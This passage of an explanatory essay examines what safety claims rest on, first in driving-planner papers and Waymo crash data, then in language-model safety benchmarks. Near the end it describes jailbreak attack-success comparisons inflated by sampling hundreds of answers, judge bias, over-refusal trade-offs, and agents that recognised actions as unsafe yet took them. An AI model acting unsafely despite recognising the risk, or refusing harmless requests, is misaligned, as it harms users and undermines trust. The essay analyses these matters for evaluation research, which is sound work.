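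The 0.90 correlation is the best evidence that a well-designed open-loop test can be informative, but it comes from only eight planners and concerns a general driving score, which rewards finishing the route as well as avoiding crashes. The *NC* part, which is closest to a safety claim, had a correlation of only 0.45. One reason may be that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which leaves little difference to rank them by.

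Wang and colleagues also cite research at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together predictably as developers train one family of planners on more data. This relationship does not hold between families. A company can therefore learn a lot from open-loop scores when improving its own planner, but the scores are less reliable when a paper compares its new design with someone else's.

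### Letting the planner drive

In Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark, the planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, such as merging or giving way, and the simulated traffic reacts to the planner's car. The *success rate* is the share of routes completed without any infraction. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that completed every route but hit one vehicle on each would have a driving score of 60 out of 100 and a success rate of zero.

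In Yao and colleagues' comparison, Zhai's camera-free design has a success rate of 0%, as its designers would have expected. VAD, which it had nearly matched on nuScenes, has a success rate of 15%, and UniAD 16%. The camera-free design also does badly on Bench2Drive's own recordings, with an L2 error of 3.64 m against 0.91 m for VAD. This supports the argument for better data, since even plain L2 error can expose a camera-free planner if the recordings are varied enough, although it can't rank planners that use cameras.

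*DriveE2E*, a 2025 benchmark paper, notes that people often design simulated scenarios by hand, and that the programs controlling other cars can behave unstably or unrealistically. It instead replays real traffic around a simulated car that moves freely, so the traffic is realistic but doesn't react to the car. Simulated camera images also differ from real ones, so a planner can fail in the CARLA simulator because of an image that would not occur on a real street.

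The scores are also noisy. Wang and colleagues put the variation in driving score between runs of the same planner at about five points, and most papers report a single run. The scoring rules also differ between versions. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under a version that deducts points for driving too slowly and 73.9 under one that reports speed separately.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, another 2026 survey, concludes that strong results on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive "are different claims". It recommends testing on at least one set of real recordings and one closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic. That is sensible, but passing both tests does not show that a planner prevents crashes on a road.

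### Five papers from 2026

Researchers kept using the nuScenes collision rate after the 2023 criticism. The abstract of *EgoFSD* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) claims a 92% reduction compared with UniAD. The abstract of *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a rate 38.7% lower than UniAD's. UniAD's rate was 0.31%, so the gain is about six fewer colliding paths in every 5,000. Both papers also report results from CARLA, and the second adds Li's road-edge measure, so the criticism had some effect.

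Five papers from 2026 give examples of what the word "safe" is now based on. *VLGA*, *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), *ExploreVLA* (2026) and *AUGUstus* (2026) were among the five results of an arXiv search, limited to that year, for "safe end-to-end autonomous driving vision-language model nuScenes collision rate". (A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images.) The fifth paper, *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026), is about one of the eight planners in Wang's comparison. This isn't a random sample, and the search terms favour papers that use the criticised metric, so the five papers can't show how common any practice is.

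| Paper | Safety wording | Test behind it | Based on the nuScenes collision rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (VLGA) | Abstract: lowest "3-second collision rate (0.18%)" among planners of its type | nuScenes recordings; also Bench2Drive, 52.7% success | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues (SafeDrive) | The name; abstract: "only 61 collisions out of 12,146 scenarios" | NAVSIM recordings; also Bench2Drive, 42.4% success | No |
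| Huang and colleagues (DriveVLM-RL) | Title: "Safe and Deployable Autonomous Driving" | CARLA, 57% success in the training town and 5.8% in four others | No |
| *ExploreVLA* | Results: "strong short-term safety-aware planning" | nuScenes recordings, 0.10% collision rate | Yes |
| *AUGUstus* | Results: a training method "reduces collisions" | NAVSIM recordings, no-collision score up from 98.8 to 99.0 | No |

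The abstract of *VLGA* is fairly careful. Yao and colleagues, from Uber and the University of Virginia, name the benchmark and say that the test was open-loop. They also accept that knowing the car's own motion distorts nuScenes scores, and focus on results without that information. But the 0.18% is hard to tell apart from the 0.21% of UniDriveVLA, the best earlier planner of the same type, because the difference is only about two paths among the 6,019 validation samples.

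The VLGA paper's tables also give a good reason to doubt the nuScenes collision rate, because a planner that scores better on it drives far worse in simulation. SparseDrive, an older planner without a language model, has a three-second collision rate of 0.15% (under a variant of the scoring), slightly lower than VLGA's. But on Bench2Drive it succeeds on 17% of routes, compared with 53% for VLGA.

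Yao and colleagues go further in their introduction, writing that "the open-loop safety pattern replicates under closed-loop control". The evidence for this is weak. VLGA's driving score is 0.71 points higher than UniDriveVLA's, well within the variation between runs, and it has 116 successful routes to UniDriveVLA's 114. It does better at emergency braking (55% against 50%), but Orion, another planner with a language model, reaches 78%.

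*ExploreVLA* and *AUGUstus* both present ordinary scores as evidence of safety. *ExploreVLA* bases its claim of "safety-aware planning" on having the lowest collision rates at one and two seconds, in a test where other cars can't react. In *AUGUstus*, the planner learns to write a prediction of nearby road users' behavior before it plans. Its no-collision score rises by 0.2 points, or about 24 of NAVSIM's roughly 12,000 test scenes. *AUGUstus* also checks that the planner hasn't simply learned to stop, and finds that its progress score rises from 83.5 to 84.2. This check is useful because standing still is the easiest way to avoid a computed collision.

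The real SafeDrive resembles the invented SafeLantern in more than its name. The "61 collisions" in its abstract are overlaps with recorded traffic. The abstract gives the Bench2Drive driving score of 66.8, but the success rate of 42.4% appears only in a later table. At that rate, SafeDrive failed to complete about 127 of the 220 routes without an infraction. Neither the driving score nor the success rate shows how many of those routes involved a crash. SafeDrive does state in its conclusion that the planner's internal safety scores "remain proxy measures" and not formal guarantees.

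SafeDrive had the best open-loop no-collision score of the eight planners in Wang's comparison, but only the fifth-best driving score in simulation. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say cost it points for driving too slowly. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that beat it in simulation, and the version of the rules they used for this comparison reports speed separately from the driving score. The reason for its lower rank in simulation will remain unknown until someone publishes a breakdown of the failed routes.

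*DriveVLM-RL* has the boldest title and the most demanding tests. Huang and colleagues use a vision-language model during training to judge how risky a situation looks, then remove it so that the finished planner can react quickly. They tested the planner by having it drive in the CARLA simulator rather than using nuScenes, and they also tried it in four towns where it had not trained.

In the training town, the planner reached its destination in 57% of drives on ten test routes, more than any of the 11 methods the paper compares it with. The abstract emphasises that its average speed at impact was 1.75 km/h, down from 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL, an earlier planner from the same team. But the new planner crashed twice as often, 0.2 times per route against 0.1. If each of the three training runs was tested once on every route, the average speeds come from about six crashes for the new planner and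 about three for VLM-RL.

In the unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell to 5.8%, while an older method, ChatScene-PPO, reached 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL still had the lowest impact speeds, averaging about 5 km/h against 11 for the other two planners in that test. This counts in its favour, because slower impacts do less harm. Huang and colleagues call it a "safety advantage" in the abstract, but the abstract omits the 5.8% success rate, which they report in the results section.

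The word "deployable" has the least support. The planner steers by an overhead map that the simulator draws from exact data on where everything is, and no real car has such a map. Under the heading "Real-World Generalization", Huang and colleagues analyse a recording from a full-size vehicle, but the planner didn't drive it. They only calculate what rewards their training method would have given. In the conclusion, they write that they have validated the method in simulation and that physical vehicles will require further work on sensor noise, unfamiliar images and real-time safety.

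## Have self-driving cars delivered the safety that papers promised?

While researchers were scoring planners on recordings and in simulators, a few companies put driverless cars on public roads. Those cars' crash records can be used to test a promise made in the introductions of many driving papers, that automation will prevent nearly all crashes because people cause nearly all of them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues begin with the promise of "a future with near-zero crashes", but then question it because it is unclear whether automated cars can avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

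*The Self-Driving Car* (McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 law and policy papers and found that such doubts were rare. In 63% of the papers, the authors strongly claimed that self-driving cars would improve road safety, and in only four did they acknowledge that the benefits were uncertain. Most authors cited a source for these benefits, but some cited news sites such as WIRED and Business Insider, and others cited government or think-tank reports in which the benefits only "could" or "might" arrive.

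### The 94% figure

The promise usually rests on a figure of 94%, which comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Mueller (2022) notes in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* that a crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, someone called an ambulance, and at least one vehicle needed a tow.

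The investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) reports that they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown. The fact sheet also states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

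The warning matters because a crash can have several causes but is assigned only one critical reason. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) describes a hypothetical driver doing 40 mph on a road that engineers made comfortable at that speed, although the limit is 30 mph. The driver takes a wide corner fast and kills a pedestrian on a badly lit crossing. The critical reason is the driver's failure to give way, but a tighter corner or a street lamp might also have saved the pedestrian.

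Officials soon dropped the warning. In 2017 Jack Danielson of NHTSA told a congressional committee that "over 90 percent of serious crashes are due to human choice and error". Elaine Chao, then transportation secretary, said much the same on television in 2018. On its web page about automated vehicles, NHTSA called the 94% figure the "critical and tragic fact" behind their potential to save lives. Ohio's programme for new transport technology went further, writing that automated vehicles would allow human error to be "omitted" from the crash equation.

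Careful researchers also repeated the claim that human errors cause more than 90% of crashes. Kalra and Paddock did so in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the think tank RAND, citing NHTSA. One citizen used the figure in testimony to Maine's legislature against vehicle safety inspections, although NHTSA's investigators had only looked at the vehicles from the outside and could easily have missed internal faults.

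In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, called the wording "dangerous" and asked NHTSA to stop using it. She told Streetsblog, in *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), that developers of self-driving cars had taken the figure to mean "Our car will just fix it." NHTSA promised to revise its website, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, and Streetsblog reported that it removed the figure within days.

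Even if human error were the sole cause of 94% of crashes, self-driving cars would reduce crashes by 94% only if they made no mistakes of their own. A car that prevented 94 of every 100 crashes but caused 30 new ones would reduce the total by 64%.

### A third of crashes, or 72%

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used the same survey to study which errors a machine would avoid. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, they sorted drivers' errors into five groups: failing to notice a hazard, misjudging what others would do, choosing badly (by driving too fast for the conditions, for instance), carrying out a manoeuvre badly, and being incapacitated by drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

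The team then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself. They assumed such vehicles would prevent a crash only if perception errors alone had caused it or a driver was incapacitated (IIHS, 2020). About 34% of crashes met that condition, according to Streetsblog's *Autonomous Vehicles Really Aren’t Perfect*.

Developers objected in Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers at Odds With Insurance Industry Study Claiming Low Estimate* (2020) that they had also programmed their cars to avoid more complex errors. A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers called the study's assumption wrong and estimated that the cars could avoid about 72% of crashes, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020).

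The objection is reasonable, since a company can program its cars not to speed, but it contradicts the study less than the headlines suggested. In IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the estimate of a third applies only "if automated systems drive too much like people". Both sides made assumptions about which mistakes future cars would avoid, and neither had tested a car.

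### Why nobody could test the promise early

The obvious test is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock worked out how long that would take.

In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving fleet is exactly that dangerous, so that its death rate *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. After 100 million miles that chance is still about one in three, so a clean record at that distance would prove little. Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which the chance falls to 5%:

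*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 275 million miles.

If a self-driving fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than human drivers' rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, when the true rate is about the same as human drivers', researchers would need to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

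Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time. It had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than half a percent of the 275 million.

Testing claims about less serious events takes fewer miles because these events happen more often. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives 3.9 million injury-free miles, and at 190 reported crashes it gives 1.6 million crash-free miles. A real fleet will have some injuries and crashes over those distances, so it would need more miles. Papers had promised fewer deaths, but evidence about ordinary crashes was always going to arrive years before evidence about deaths.

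The formula also assumes that the fleet's death rate stays the same. But companies keep changing their software, so miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's.

### What the crash reports show

By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver. That was too few to conclude much about deaths but plenty to assess ordinary crashes. Comparing those crashes fairly with human drivers' crashes was difficult because people leave about half of theirs unreported, whereas from 2021 NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

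Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint from July, dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes, or involved a car that a human was driving, plus two with descriptions too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

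For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They considered the type of impact, the damage, any injuries and the likely reason for any tow. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, and to be cautious they counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

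Of the 159 crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. The comparison group was human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The researchers left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
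| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction in crashes is 60% to 75%. Austin's two crashes are too few to support a conclusion about that city. Waymo's miles and human miles are also distributed differently across the areas, which could distort the total, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles only changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%.

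The result depends much more on how three researchers read short and partly redacted crash descriptions, which they name as perhaps their main limitation. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than human drivers, while counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases would give 88% fewer than human drivers.

However, Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of its 308 "no" cases, or 45%, were really reportable. Across all companies, police involvement appears in 16% of the reports for "no" cases, compared with 68% for "yes" cases. The finding that Waymo's cars crashed less often seems solid, though the exact percentage seems unreliable.

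Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Three cyclist crashes are too few to tell whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers around bicycles. None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but at the human rate for these areas, 50 million miles of driving would produce only about one fatal crash on average, and none about a third of the time.

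IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The preprint cautions about the word "safe" because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

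The 68% doesn't settle the 2020 argument over whether the figure should be a third or 72%, because both figures assumed that every vehicle drives itself. Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, who sometimes run into them. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was probably not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and some of those presumably wouldn't happen if the other cars were automated too. But for this fleet at least, the 2020 assumption that self-driving cars would only prevent crashes caused by human perception errors and incapacity now looks too pessimistic.

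### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published larger comparisons. Their latest covers more than 220 million driverless miles and finds 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. (The match with the old 94% is a coincidence.)

Such percentages are based on few crashes. In an earlier version of the figures on its website, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than expected over 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025, a difference of 35. Human drivers would have had about 38, and Waymo's cars had about three. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, but one or two more crashes would change the percentage noticeably.

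How safe self-driving cars appear can depend as much on the human crash rate used for comparison as on the cars' own crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues include only crashes that police recorded, across a region that includes Oakland. The two studies also count Waymo's own injury crashes differently, at 0.77 and 0.31 per million miles respectively.

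Both studies try to compare human drivers and self-driving cars on equal terms, and both find a large reduction in San Francisco, 90% in Waymo's study and 76% in IIHS's. Combining one number from each study could give a reduction anywhere from 39% to 96%. Both teams cite the same checklist for crash-rate studies, which recommends reconciling differences in crash reporting, but they did so in different ways.

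Waymo's employees have an interest in the outcome, but they use legally required crash reports and list which ones they counted, so outsiders can check that part. The mileage is harder to check because IIHS also had to get it from Waymo. The error would have to be large to overturn the result, since 64 crashes would match the human rate only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

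The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Even 220 million miles is less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if nobody died.

### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Of the 159 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 89 involved Waymo cars (counting those with a human supervisor), 50 involved Cruise cars, 10 involved Zoox cars and 10 involved cars from other companies. Nobody can tell from these numbers which company's cars are the most dangerous, because only Waymo publishes enough exposure data. The others release little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to publish it.

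Crash reports alone are not enough to tell whether Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than human drivers, because the crash rate also depends on how many miles the cars drove. Cruise's cars had 41 crashes with no driver on board. If they had covered 5 million miles, their rate would be 8.2 crashes per million miles, twice the human rate. If they had covered 20 million, it would be about half the human rate.

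Waymo's record may not be typical of other companies. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage, so the only fleet that outsiders can judge may well be among the safest. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Uber's programme ended after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Outsiders can't tell from these crashes how either fleet compared with human drivers without knowing how many miles it drove.

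IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place, and to say whether a human was supervising. Waymo supports better reporting. IIHS also warns that having three people read every crash description won't work for much longer, because the number of crashes is growing with the fleets.

### From one fleet to a planner in a paper

The evidence supports the claim that one fleet, Waymo's driverless cars, crashed less often per mile than human drivers on ordinary streets in the places where it operated. A lower average crash rate doesn't rule out serious individual failures. In 2026, federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

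Waymo has shown that automation can be safer than human driving, which was an open question when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The claim that automation is safer in general is much broader, because it also covers companies that publish no mileage, cities with snow, and cars that haven't been built yet. Supporting it would take similar records from several companies in a wider range of conditions.

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence that a new planner in a research paper is safe. A robotaxi's crash rate depends on its planner, but also on its sensors, its maintenance, the staff who assist it remotely, and the company's decisions about where it may drive. If a paper opens with Waymo's results and then reports a lower collision rate on the nuScenes dataset, the safety gain it cites is real but came from a different system.

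To show that a planner itself prevents crashes, researchers would need to run otherwise identical cars with and without it on similar roads. Suppose the cars start at Waymo's rate of 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles and the new planner cuts that by a third, the same size of improvement that the invented SafeLantern abstract reported. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 92 million miles with the new planner and 92 million without it. The total, about 184 million miles, is more than all the driverless miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025.

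## What stands behind "safe" in papers on language models?

Safety claims in papers on language models almost never rest on evidence like Waymo's crash record. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted used evidence from deployed systems. Such evidence is harder to collect for language models than for cars. A crash causes visible damage at a known place, but bad medical advice may harm someone weeks later whom the developer has never heard of. So researchers score the model's answers instead, mostly by counting refusals, successful attacks or correct answers.

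### From a score to "safer"

A higher refusal rate shows that a model is safer only if several conditions hold. The harmful requests in the test must resemble what people with bad intentions would type. Answers to those requests must give such people real help, beyond what they could easily find with a web search. The refusals must also not cause harm themselves. A model that refused everything would score 100%, but it would also refuse to tell someone which painkillers are dangerous together.

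Researchers have therefore built separate tests of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tend to have worse over-refusal scores. If a paper reports only refusals, a model that has started refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, will look safer.

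Researchers also use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two such rates can be compared. In one case, a paper reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts against a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. But the new attack had collected 392 answers to each prompt and submitted the most promising one for judgment, while the older attack had one answer per prompt.

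That difference alone can produce an enormous gap. If a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

The same model would look 1% vulnerable under one counting rule and 98% vulnerable under another, so a claim that a model "resists attacks" means little until the reader knows how many tries the attacker had.

The next problem is the judge, which is usually another program that decides whether an answer was harmful. Suppose a share *h* of a model's answers are really harmful, the judge catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The measured rate will on average be

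*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*).

A judge can make one model look clearly more dangerous than another that is equally safe, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a team's judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

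The prompts used to test a model's safety may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break AI companies' usage rules, and found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts about politics would clearly break OpenAI's rules, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, which may show only that they answer reasonable questions. Chouldechova and colleagues argue from selected cases, so they don't show what share of published comparisons have these problems.

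A high truthfulness score does not show that a model is honest. TruthfulQA, a popular test, has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. A model with a higher score probably misleads fewer people about those subjects. Researchers also use TruthfulQA in work on deception, but the test checks whether answers are true, while honesty depends on whether the model believes what it says. A model that lied whenever it benefited from lying could still get full marks if the test gave it no reason to lie.

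Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, raise a related objection to tests in which a model reads a description of a situation and says what it would do. In one such test, the model plays a babysitter who chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can act, has to work out the situation for itself from emails, files and chat messages, and then act rather than pick an option. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that nobody yet knows how well the answers predict the actions. There is some evidence that models' actions differ from their answers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, lists several in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took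 it anyway.

### Do benchmark makers check these steps?

About half of the papers that introduce a benchmark for language models offer some evidence that it measures what it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced such a benchmark, which 29 experts then read. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often for alignment concepts like "harmlessness". Such evidence appeared in 53.4% of the papers, a generous count because it includes those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

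Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters when results are close. If one model refuses 94% of 200 harmful prompts and another refuses 91%, the difference is six prompts, which could easily be luck.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. Bean and colleagues describe the 47.8% once as a share of the definitions and once as a share of all the benchmarks. If the first is right, contested definitions make up about 37% of all the benchmarks. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, and only 8.1% of them, about 36, were on alignment.

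### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety benchmark can also measure something real other than safety. In 2024 Ren and colleagues, whose technical sense of "safetywashing" appeared earlier, tested how closely models' safety scores track their general ability.

They first needed a single number for ability, so they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of things like school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so this sum, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation.

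For each safety benchmark, they then computed the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores, orienting every benchmark so that higher meant safer. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
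|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite manipulative prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
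| WMDP (biology part) | It lacks knowledge that could help with weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability. TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 0.83 with training compute, so a company could expect a better truthfulness score just from training a bigger model. With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could be chance, and the correlations for Discrim-Eval and the human-written jailbreaks fall within that range.

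Small changes to a safety test can reverse its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text doesn't give enough information to answer and another where it does. The correlation was −0.37 for the first set and 0.77 for the second. BBQ includes the second set as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a measure of safety.

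The clearest example is calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score, where lower is better, adds together two things:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its score is 0.0025 + 0.09, or about 0.09. Lower scores are better, and the overconfident model scores lower because it is right more often, even though its calibration error (the first term) is larger. A paper that used the Brier score to compare these models would credit the wrong one with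 better calibration.

### Can a capability gain be a safety gain?

Gains in general capability can make a model safer. If a model stops telling people that a common misconception is true, fewer people will act on it, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger data centre. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. A correlation across 26 models also doesn't discredit an experiment on one model. If researchers apply a new training method and the TruthfulQA score rises while general ability stays the same, the improvement should be credited to the method.

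Ren and colleagues answer that such controls rarely last. Once a benchmark becomes popular, people improve their scores in whatever way works, and making the model more capable usually works. They add that greater capability also makes deliberate misuse more dangerous, as the WMDP result suggests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

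Both points hold because they concern different claims. A rising TruthfulQA score can support the claim that a new model repeats fewer misconceptions, but it can't show that safety research caused the improvement, and it doesn't measure the risk of misuse.

### One label, many rankings

Later studies found that safety benchmarks also often disagree with one another. Desai and colleagues grouped their benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure. Two reasoning tests usually ranked the models similarly, but two tests of bias, of refusal or of unsafe-content detection often didn't, and the correlation between them was frequently near zero or negative. As Ren had found for some benchmarks, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to others in their own group.

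A shared scoring format also predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). The judges may be one cause, since free-form answers scored by a language model formed a cluster of their own.

BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. One of its questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of prejudice or because of a careless error. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

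They don't conclude that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties. If it does, one bias test would be weak support for a paper's claim that its model is less biased.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, but second to last at resisting malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. On R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of other agents' behaviour are safe, it called 96% of the harmless records unsafe, the worst result of the 18.

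The way AgentHarm is scored may explain why Llama-3.1-8B came first. The score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, regardless of whether it refused, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that declines. Llama-3.1-8B also had one of the lowest scores on a test of scientific knowledge. If it does little harm because it lacks ability, a more capable successor could do more harm without being any more willing to.

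R-Judge has a scoring problem of its own. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

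Whether R-Judge results track general capability also depends on the score used. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

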